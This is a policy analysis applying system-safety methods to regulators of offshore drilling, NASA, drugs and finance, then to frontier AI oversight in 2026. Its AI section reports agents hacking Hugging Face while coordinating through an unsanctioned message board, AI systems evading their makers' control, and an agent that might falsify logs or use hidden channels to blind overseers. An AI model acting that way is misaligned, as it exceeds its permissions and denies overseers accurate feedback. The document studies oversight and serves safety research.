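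The new safety bureau improved slowly. The GAO put Interior's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk federal programmes in 2011. In 2016 it reported that the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies written before the spill. A year later it called for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders, who had begun several reforms without consulting their staff enough. The Chemical Safety Board found a weakness in the new safety management rule. Marine Technology News reports that companies had to analyse their hazards but did not have to reduce the risk to any set level or document why they had chosen their safeguards, so a weak analysis could satisfy the rule.

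### One body again

An order had created the two bureaus, so another order could abolish them. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed such an order on 10 July 2026, creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The order "reunifies" leasing and safety, the two jobs that conflict most directly when a well is approved, under one director. The merger leaves out royalty collection, so it does not fully restore the old MMS.

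The department has linked the new agency's work to President Donald Trump's policy of "American Energy Dominance" and promised to maintain strong oversight. People who had investigated the regulators after the spill warned that the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that leading Democrats in Congress made the same argument when they asked for an investigation of the merger. A merger could have practical benefits, such as fewer handovers between the people who lease a tract and those who review the drilling. The commission wanted to keep the safety body inside Interior so that it could coordinate more easily with the leasing office, but to give it independent legal authority.

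The agency's first weeks show more about its priorities than its performance. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*, describes a proposed leasing notice for seabed minerals, issued within a week of the order. In August the agency proposed changes to the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, one of the regions where the commission had wanted stricter requirements. The Interior Department says in *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* that it aims to "modernize and refine" the rules. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, calls the proposal the administration's second attempt to roll them back.

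As with the shuttle, a few years without an accident would prove little about the merger. The number of inspectors per facility, the permits engineers refuse or send back, and the near misses companies report would give earlier evidence. It would also help to know whether a safety engineer who disagrees with the director can take the matter outside the agency, as Norway's two ministries once allowed.

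At the end of August the merged agency's first head, acting director Matt Giacona, was already preparing to leave for Halliburton, the company that had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The move does not show that he favoured the industry while in office. But specialists in offshore drilling have few other employers, which makes it difficult to build a regulator that is both expert and independent.

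## What the cases share and how far the method can be trusted, 2009 to 2026

Like the offshore regulators, NASA and the FDA found it hard to be both expert and independent.

### Six flaws in four fields

The table shows whether this and other control flaws were reported among the overseers in each field. "Study" means a system-theoretic study reported the flaw, whether or not an official inquiry also did. "Inquiry only" means only official investigators reported it, and "Absent" means neither made it a main finding.

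| Flaw | Spaceflight | Drugs | Finance | Offshore oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff depend on those they check | Study: engineers advising the technical authority also worked on projects | Study: company fees paid for part of the FDA's reviews | Study: banks paid the agencies that rated them | Inquiry only: safety and revenue staff answered to one director |
| The controlled party supplies the feedback | Study: the authority relied on analyses by programme and contractor staff | Study: the FDA relied mainly on Merck's trials | Study: regulators relied on ratings that banks paid for | Inquiry only: companies had no duty to report near misses |
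| Several bodies share duties without coordination | Study: staff disagreed about who should hold safety duties | Study: the FDA, Merck and doctors relied on one another | Study: several regulators, with none clearly in charge | Absent: one agency held the main duties |
| Powers are too weak to act on warnings | Study: a safety panel could review only unusual events | Study: the surveillance office could only advise | Absent: the SEC had powers it did not use | Inquiry only: opposition delayed a safety management rule |
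| Overseers hold false beliefs about risk | Study: managers saw foam strikes as a maintenance matter | Study: FDA staff thought a new label had dealt with the problem | Study: regulators expected firms to police themselves | Inquiry only: the agency did not act on evidence that blowout preventers were unreliable |
| Controls decay after success | Study: safe flights bred complacency | Absent | Absent | Study: controls fell behind as drilling moved deeper |

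All four fields share three flaws: safety staff who lack independence, feedback that comes from the party being controlled, and false beliefs about risk. All six entries for spaceflight come from studies, but only one entry for offshore oil does. The difference reflects where analysts have looked, since Leveson's group worked on NASA for years.

Some entries are matters of judgement. The finding about credit ratings appears in two cells, and officials disagreed about whether the SEC's powers were too weak. The last offshore entry describes controls that failed to keep up with the industry, which is not quite the same as the complacency in the NASA models.

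### The same failures in other industries

Venkat Venkatasubramanian and Zhizun Zhang, who both worked on the signed graph of the bank-dealer, compared disasters across more industries in *TeCSMART* (2016). They divided society into seven layers: equipment, plant, management, market, regulators, government and the public. Every layer has the parts of a control loop, so the same kinds of failure can occur in each. For example, a sensor can read too high, too low, too late or not at all. In these terms, an engineer who gives the plant manager an over-optimistic production forecast is a sensor that reads too high.

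Zhang applied the framework to 12 disasters between 1984 and 2012, including Bhopal, both shuttle losses, the financial crisis, Deepwater Horizon and the Fukushima nuclear accident. From official reports and other sources, Zhang identified more than 700 failures and sorted them into five classes (monitoring, decisions, actions, communication and structure) with 19 subclasses. Zhang also published a comparison of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and the subprime mortgage crisis.

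All three had failures at every layer. Operating failures were more common lower down, and failures by controllers dominated higher up. Several specific patterns recurred:

- Training was poor in the bottom three layers. BP had cut the refinery's training department from 28 people to eight, and the power company's operators did not recognise signs of an emergency.
- Managers missed important information. The rating agency Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it developed a model of their layered risks in late 2006.
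- Regulators acted late or not at all. The workplace safety regulator had not comprehensively inspected any of the refinery's 29 process units. The Federal Reserve began routine examinations of banks' subprime subsidiaries only in July 2007, with a pilot programme.

The comparison suggests that the table needs a row for skill, which NASA lost through contracting and the Minerals Management Service never had enough of. Citigroup adds a clear case of divided supervision, because the Federal Reserve oversaw the whole company but relied on one agency to watch its main bank and on the SEC to watch its securities firm.

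The finding that the disasters look alike is weaker than it sounds, because the classes are so broad that almost any accident would include failures in all of them. One, for example, covers every failure to make the right decision in time. Zhang's procedure also does not have a second person classify the failures independently, so it does not show how much the pattern depends on the classifier.

### Would another analyst reach the same result?

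Researchers have tested this for CAST, usually by comparing it with AcciMap, a method Rasmussen developed. An AcciMap analyst charts an accident's causes by system level, from government to equipment, and draws arrows between them.

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two that used STAMP shared 65 per cent of the causes they identified, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38 per cent. The overlap between the two methods was only 8 per cent. The STAMP figure comes from one pair of studies, but the low overlap between methods suggests the choice of method strongly affects which causes an investigator reports.

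In a larger test, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) trained 30 safety professionals in CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet. Each analysed the 2018 accident in which an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. For CAST, they received a finished control structure and a list of 17 causes. They had to assign each cause to one of 14 control or feedback links and then choose the type of failure.

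The test measured agreement with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. If *H* is the number of choices that both analysts made, *F* and *M* the numbers that only one or the other made, and *R* the number that both rejected, then

score = (*HR* − *FM*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*R* + *F*)(*R* + *M*)).

With 17 causes and 14 links, there are 238 possible assignments. If two analysts each assign every cause to one link and agree on nine, then *H* is 9, *F* and *M* are each 8, *R* is 213, and the score is about 0.49. The median score for agreement between different CAST analysts over both steps was also about 0.49, compared with 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. The researchers wanted at least 0.8.

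*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* found that CAST analysts who repeated the work a month later matched their earlier choice of failure type only 43 per cent of the time on average. An earlier paper by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), compared the results of all three methods with an expert analysis and judged none of them satisfactory.

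These tests may understate what experienced analysts can do, because only two of the 30 people claimed even medium expertise in CAST and each analysis took an hour. But the participants had an easier task than a real investigator, because they did not have to find the causes or decide which controllers to draw. Those decisions matter a great deal in studies of regulators, as when Spencer drew the financial regulators as a single controller.

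CAST is more consistent than its main rivals, but a finding from a single analyst needs other support. Official inquiries support most of the findings on NASA and the FDA, though they were also among the analysts' main sources.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

An analyst who knows that Vioxx caused heart attacks also knows which of the FDA's many warnings mattered, but officials at the time did not. Most warnings come to nothing, as most alerts did in the British trial of searches for drug side effects. A study that traces one correct warning back through an agency can therefore make ordinary caution look like negligence.

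CAST's focus on why each decision made sense at the time discourages blame, but analysts still choose which decisions to examine when they already know the outcome. Using STPA in advance, as Leveson's group did with NASA's technical authority, avoids more of this hindsight problem, though nobody has tested the group's predictions.

Another problem is that most of the agencies in these studies had already failed. Suppose that in nine of ten agencies that suffered disasters, the safety staff depended on the people they checked. That dependence would be a strong candidate for a cause if it existed in only three of ten similar agencies that had no disaster, but it would not help explain the disasters if it existed in nine. No published system-theoretic study appears to have made this comparison for regulators.

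### The argument with two theories of organisations

In 2009 *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, raised a similar objection to the two leading sociological accounts of safety, criticising one as too pessimistic and the other as too optimistic.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable where a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (interactive complexity) and trouble spreads too quickly to stop (tight coupling). He also argued that extra safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, for instance, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

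Leveson and colleagues accepted that complexity and coupling raise risk, and that backup devices can do harm. But they denied that accidents are inevitable in whole industries, because engineers can choose simpler designs and looser coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, handle separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so one mistake rarely spreads. They also pointed out that Perrow's chart rated nuclear weapons as high-risk, though none had ever detonated by accident, and manufacturing as low-risk, though it includes accident-prone refineries.

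The argument about design is persuasive, but the record of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence. As with the shuttle, a long run without a disaster is possible even when the risk is substantial, and the political scientist Scott Sagan had documented alarming near misses with these weapons.

High reliability theory began with studies of organisations that had good safety records, including air traffic control and two American aircraft carriers. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others credited these records to habits such as constant attention to possible failures and letting front-line staff make decisions in a crisis. Leveson and colleagues objected that studying only successful organisations cannot show that these habits caused the success. Unlike NASA, the organisations also had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely, and they rarely faced conflicts between safety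 and their other goals.

The group also objected that reliability and safety are different things. As in the English chemical plant, every part of the Mars Polar Lander worked as specified before it crashed in 1999. Its software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Similarly, a regulator can reliably follow every procedure and still fail to control the danger. Bear Stearns, for example, was meeting the SEC's requirements when the run began.

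Leveson and colleagues also examined the advice to let front-line staff decide. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, which works because calling it off is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, though, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off. Drug regulators also lack an option that is nearly always safe.

Leveson's group has mostly studied failures, so the objection to studying only successes applies to it in reverse. The group discussed one clear success, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding. No submarine in the programme had been lost through a hull failure in 45 years. But the group warned against copying it elsewhere, because the Navy faces no competitors and flooding is always disastrous for a submarine's mission, so safety and performance seldom conflict. Leveson and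 colleagues proposed studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and hospitals over time as their circumstances change. Such research could supply the missing comparison between success and failure if it included regulators and looked for the same flaws in good and bad periods.

### Politics as a control problem

People disagree about what a regulator should aim for, whereas a thermostat has a set target. The law gave the Minerals Management Service conflicting goals. An analyst who calls its weak oversight a control flaw assumes that safety should have come first, and some of the politicians in charge may not have agreed.

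Engineers who use control theory have acknowledged part of this difficulty. Venkatasubramanian, Luo and Zhang (2019), in *Control of complex sociotechnical systems*, write that above the level of a single plant, "control" turns into "management", because human behaviour "cannot be reduced to a set of equations". They recommend game theory, which models people who pursue their own goals and respond to one another. Game theory would suit the drug companies' negotiations with the FDA over user fees better than a control loop does, because each side can anticipate what the other will do.

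In their 2009 paper, Leveson and colleagues replied to the charge of rigidity by arguing that policies, shared values and an organisation's culture control behaviour, as well as military-style command. They also wrote that a STAMP analysis should include the political setting. This breadth makes the method more realistic but less precise, since an analyst who counts every influence as control can describe almost any failure as inadequate control.

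*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for questions that science can inform but not settle, including how much risk is acceptable. On this view, legislators can use STAMP to estimate how a budget cut would affect a regulator's inspections, but they still have to decide whether the saving is worth the danger.

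### Recent studies of public bodies

MIT's publications list for the method shows that researchers are still applying it to government. A January 2025 CAST study examined the Federal Aviation Administration and the Sikorsky S-92A helicopter. The helicopter does not meet the certification rules for landing on raised platforms, but it mainly serves the offshore industry, under exemptions that the agency authorised. The researchers analysed a hypothetical accident closely based on a real incident and found unsafe decisions by flight crews, operators, the manufacturer and the agency. Using a hypothetical accident reduced hindsight bias, although the researchers still chose how it would unfold.

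A May 2025 master's thesis applied CAST to the US Navy's overhaul of the aircraft carrier George Washington, during which sailors lived in a shipyard and some died by suicide. It traced the danger to staffing, planning and poor feedback, and to the Navy's assumptions about how much hardship sailors could bear. A system dynamics model added a reinforcing loop in which shortages of people and money make it harder to fix the conditions that cause further shortages.

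Two STPA studies found flaws that also appear in the table. For a 2023 report to the FDA on how American laboratories exchange test results, the MIT group and a partner firm interviewed 50 people and found that several agencies shared oversight but left gaps between them. In September 2025 the group reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, used feedback about its health software late or not at all. These agencies had known problems, so the studies do not supply the missing examples of success. The studies were also done largely by the researchers who developed the method, and no independent team has repeated them yet.

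In 2024, experts from the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA reported benefits and limitations after trying STPA on real systems.

Leveson has also taken her dispute with high reliability theory into medicine. Her January 2026 white paper, *Safety-III*, presents the systems approach as an alternative for hospitals and says that industries using it, particularly aviation, have cut their accident rates significantly. But aircraft, training and air traffic control improved at the same time, so the effect of the approach on aviation's record is hard to isolate. Hospitals could provide a better test if some adopted the approach before others and all of them counted harm to patients in the same way.

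## Which patterns appear in AI oversight, 2022 to 2026

Oversight of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, is a few years old, and several researchers have tried to apply system safety to it without waiting for a disaster. Aviation, by contrast, had decades of accidents to learn from before hospitals began to copy its methods.

### Who has brought the method to AI

Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, made one of the first attempts in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It restated seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book for AI, including that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe and that systems drift toward higher risk. One of Dobbe's examples is a Tesla that drove into a lorry trailer crossing a Florida highway in 2016 while on Autopilot, killing the driver. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged, but the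 National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on the automation. As with the pilots near Cali, an investigation that considered only the driver would have missed the design problem.

Dobbe also applied Ashby's four conditions for control to a Dutch scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had used a risk classification system, and Dobbe argues that their model of the process should have included what a false accusation does to a family. The AI in that case was part of the controller, whereas frontier models and the companies that build them are what a regulator would have to control.

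*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from Challenger, Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX and other failures. AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies things. The paper describes familiar conditions, such as constant rush, hidden bad news and safety staff without a veto. It does not include a CAST analysis. Because it draws mostly on disasters, it cannot show how often the same conditions exist in organisations that have not had one.

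Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside a company and identified unsafe control actions, such as shutting the agent down too late after it leaks code. The paper also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned service reliability, though, and the engineers already knew which incidents had happened.

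Mylius's analysis covers only the company. No published study appears to have applied CAST or STPA to a government body that oversees AI, so the comparisons below rest on news reports, legal commentary and outside reviews of companies, and are much less thorough than the studies of NASA or the FDA.

### Feedback that the companies supply

Outsiders rely heavily on AI companies for evidence about the companies' models, much as the FDA relied mainly on Merck's trials to judge Vioxx. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published some of the most detailed outside reviews. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The public sources METR listed included Anthropic's documents, outside research and its own tests of the model. METR also used evidence that Anthropic supplied privately, including a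 nonpublic version of the report.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research, and then an updated version. In the update, METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's report and expected the company to publish them. Outside review can therefore improve a company's account of its own risks, even when the reviewer cannot demand a correction.

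METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies could redact the report, but METR stated that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A more difficult test came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The agents coordinated through a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but twice invited the investigators back because the data behind earlier versions of their report had been limited.

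AI oversight differs from drug oversight in two important ways. American law requires drug companies to report side effects to the FDA, while METR's investigators need an invitation. But outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale. METR had measured how well several Claude models completed software tasks before it reviewed Anthropic's report, whereas few outsiders could have afforded a trial like the one that exposed Vioxx's risks.

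AI also adds a problem that none of the earlier cases had. At Walkerton, staff invented the chlorine readings, but an AI agent with access to its own logs or a hidden channel might itself deprive its overseers of accurate feedback, without any help from the company. Inaccurate feedback carries over strongly from the earlier cases to AI, and it is probably the flaw that matters most, because every other control depends on what the controller can see.

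### Safety staff without a veto

Kroll and colleagues write that AI companies' targets reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers lack the power to stop a launch. NASA's safety offices were in much the same position before the Columbia accident. The evidence Kroll and colleagues give from large technology companies is mostly about social media. They cite Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

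About two and a half years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, its risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates could hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, which helped to remove the warning.

Appointing an official critic is not enough, according to Kroll and colleagues. In team experiments, an appointed devil's advocate has had little effect when the others saw the objections as a formality. A real critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. It also helps if the organisation has agreed in advance that certain objections will stop a project, so that staff do not have to win the argument each time.

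The main difference is that NASA and the FDA were public bodies that Congress or the president could reorganise. AI companies' safety staff are private employees, more like the risk managers at Bear Stearns who worked close to the traders. A government could protect safety staff who report a danger, but it could not easily give them a veto. The pattern carries over only partly, since Kroll and colleagues infer it at AI developers largely from other industries.

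### A testing centre in the department of commerce

The US government's main tester of AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

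The department also promotes the industry. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) describes another Commerce centre that links American AI companies with government agencies that might buy from them. This resembles the double role of the Minerals Management Service, although Commerce does not collect royalties on AI models and CAISSI does not issue permits.

In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both groups could be right, since NASA faced a similar trade-off when it moved technical authority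 into its field centres.

The move takes the officials further from Commerce's sales role but closer to people whose job is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The same month, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate that effort.

There is no published evidence that anyone has altered a test result, so the pattern only partly carries over to AI. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Without those reports, outsiders would find it hard to notice if politics did affect the results. The Associated Press contrasts this with the government's car crash tests, whose data is public.

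### Borrowed powers

The FDA's surveillance office could recommend withdrawing a drug but could not order it. No US law clearly lets the government approve AI models, yet in 2026 the government strongly influenced when the public could use some of them.

In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make companies submit models for vetting, and proposed voluntary tests instead. The president's order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security noted that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

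Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and the company temporarily disabled them. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that what happened to Anthropic showed other companies what might happen to them if they refused a request.

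Congress did not design export controls to judge whether an AI model is safe. A system safety analyst would ask when this control action should start and stop, and no public document answers this. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

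In September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. The pact depends on companies choosing to comply, as did the SEC's programme for investment banks and Ontario's guideline on reporting unsafe water.

AI oversight only partly repeats the patterns of the earlier cases. American AI overseers have weak formal powers, like the regulators in those cases, but their informal influence is strong and hard to predict. This creates the risk of an unsafe restriction, in addition to the familiar risk of a warning that nobody can act on. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the government's actions in June were excessive for the safety problems it had found.

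### Who is responsible for what

Responsibility for AI in Washington changed hands several times in 2026. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that about six months before the October move, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help run CAISSI. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made it necessary to bring its leaders closer. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a plan for a separate AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

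Officials at Walkerton assumed that someone else would follow up, whereas here several offices want a role in the same decisions, so conflicting instructions are more of a danger than no instructions. A gap analysis would be the natural way to check whether any safety duty is unassigned, but nobody outside the government can do one while the framework is secret. The pattern carries over strongly to AI oversight, though the evidence for poor coordination comes mostly from unnamed officials.

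### Mistaking a good test result for safety

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments, for treating safety mainly as a property of models. Like the English chemical plant's computer, which worked as specified, a model can pass its tests and still cause harm in the setting where people use it.

The developers of an American hospital algorithm wanted to find the sickest patients and used each patient's past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had worried about bias but did not see it in their choice of measure. Bear Stearns's regulators made a similar mistake with a liquidity test that assumed lenders would keep lending.

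AI's overseers have had a published warning that an FDA reviewer in 1999 did not. The International AI Safety Report concluded that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, so an official who treats a high score as proof of safety is ignoring that advice. The pattern from drug oversight carries over to AI only in part, because there is little public evidence about what American officials conclude from the tests they see.

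System safety writers may themselves overlook how AI systems behave. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and look for danger in how people and organisations use it. The Hugging Face hack does not fit this view easily. The company's controls clearly mattered, but so did the agents' behaviour, and an analyst who left it out would have an incomplete model of the process.

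### Little sign yet of slow decay

The complacency that Leveson's group modelled in Ontario and at NASA needs a long quiet period to develop, and AI oversight has not had one. Trump's election led to a strong move toward deregulation in early 2025, which Dobbe described. By June 2026, about 18 months after that move began, the same administration was restricting models because Mythos had shown how well AI could hack.

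This pattern carries over only weakly to AI. Offshore drilling is a better comparison, because its technology moved into deep water faster than the rules changed. AI companies also work under what Kroll and colleagues call permanent rush, a pressure similar to that of NASA's launch schedule. If the next few years pass without a serious accident, complacency could still follow.

### Proposals to copy another regulator

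Most proposals for regulating AI have borrowed from an existing agency. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a detailed system for approving models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs:

1. A model enters the process if its developer plans to train it with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. Before training starts, the regulator must authorise it. The company describes the model, its expected abilities and its security measures.
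3. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to meet each one.
4. After training, the company's evidence is checked against the list.
5. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its release and for monitoring it afterwards.

*Certified Safe* supports the comparison by citing aviation's record of two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in an aircraft the Federal Aviation Administration had certified. Boeing had argued that a new flight control system was safe partly because it had worked in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX was different. AI companies could make the same mistake by assuming that a tested model will be safe in a new product.

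In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval process for AI like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). The White House had ruled this out in July, when its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require licences (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

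Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI oversight body similar to Finra, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's authority. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), independent experts would review AI models, and the companies would pay for the staff and computing power. Bessent's plan is similar, though in July it was unclear who would fund it or which tests it would require.

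This would help with hiring skilled staff, which is hard on CAISI's budget. Leveson suggested something similar for oil companies. But a regulator that depends on a few companies for its money would be in a worse position than the FDA, which collects fees from a whole industry. If one of three large funders withdrew, the regulator might lose a third of its income. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fees in law, so that no company could withhold them after an unwelcome finding.

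### What does not carry over from drugs and aircraft

Merck's APPROVe trial settled the argument about Vioxx by counting heart attacks and strokes, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use and no agreed list of harms to count. *Certified Safe* includes writing a complete list of requirements, and reliable experiments to test them, among its five main obstacles.

Even with a clear list, tests could miss dangerous behaviour that is rare per task but frequent at scale. Suppose a regulator gives a model 10,000 test tasks and the model does nothing dangerous. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model carrying out ten million tasks a day would do something dangerous about 3,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that the test tasks are like the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

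Vioxx tablets sold in 2004 were the same as those sold in 1999, but a developer can change an AI model after release, and customers can connect it to new tools or give it new tasks. An approval may therefore soon be out of date. Release is also a poor time for the only check. METR's study of agents inside four companies covered risks that exist before public release, and *Certified Safe* warns that a company could avoid approval by using a model internally.

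A few companies hold most of the AI expertise. This makes supervision easier in one way, because the regulator would oversee perhaps half a dozen developers, far fewer than the facilities each offshore inspector had to cover. But the regulator must also hire from those companies or accept their explanations. The offshore agency had the same problem, although the technology it regulated stayed useful for decades.

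Finally, the FDA's powers grew out of deaths that people could count. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing the poison diethylene glycol after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died, and in 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Congress tightened the rules in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. AI has caused documented harm, including to the Dutch families and the hospital patients, but the catastrophes that people most want frontier regulation to prevent have not happened. There is little for CAST to analyse, so STPA is the better tool. Near misses such as the Hugging Face hack are the closest thing to an accident record.

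### The case against approval

Opponents of approval argue that it would do more harm than good. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed the success of a new Chinese model partly on America's push for government approval. OpenAI accepted its limited release in June but said such a process should not become the norm.

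The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that conditions tend to spread, so a government that first requires safeguards against cyberweapons might later ask why a model disagrees with its policies. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears that a president could favour a friendly company or deny a rival party early access. The institute prefers voluntary testing, while the center wants Congress to write rules that include disclosure and court review. Both objections apply most strongly to secret White House approval and less to an agency with published standards.

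There is little evidence on the harm done by delaying AI releases. OpenAI's limited release lasted 12 days before Axios reported that the government had cleared a wide launch, compared with six months for Vioxx's priority review. But the number of days understates the harm, because a company that cannot predict a decision may put off investment or release a weaker product. As with the FDA's drug reviews, delay can also withhold benefits, since a model that can find security flaws may also help people fix them.

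To settle whether approval is worth its cost, the two sides would have to agree on how likely an accident is. Suppose approval costs the economy $20 billion a year and might prevent an accident costing $10 trillion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 0.01% should reject even a perfect system, while someone who puts it at 1% should accept one that removes more than a fifth of the risk. No accident record exists to show who is right, and neither RANE nor Sacks offers an estimate.

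Foreign models and models that anyone can download are a harder problem for supporters of approval. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them, and that limits on Chinese models are part of a separate dispute over access and government purchasing. The FDA can stop an imported drug at the border and ask a manufacturer to withdraw a dangerous one, but a developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded.
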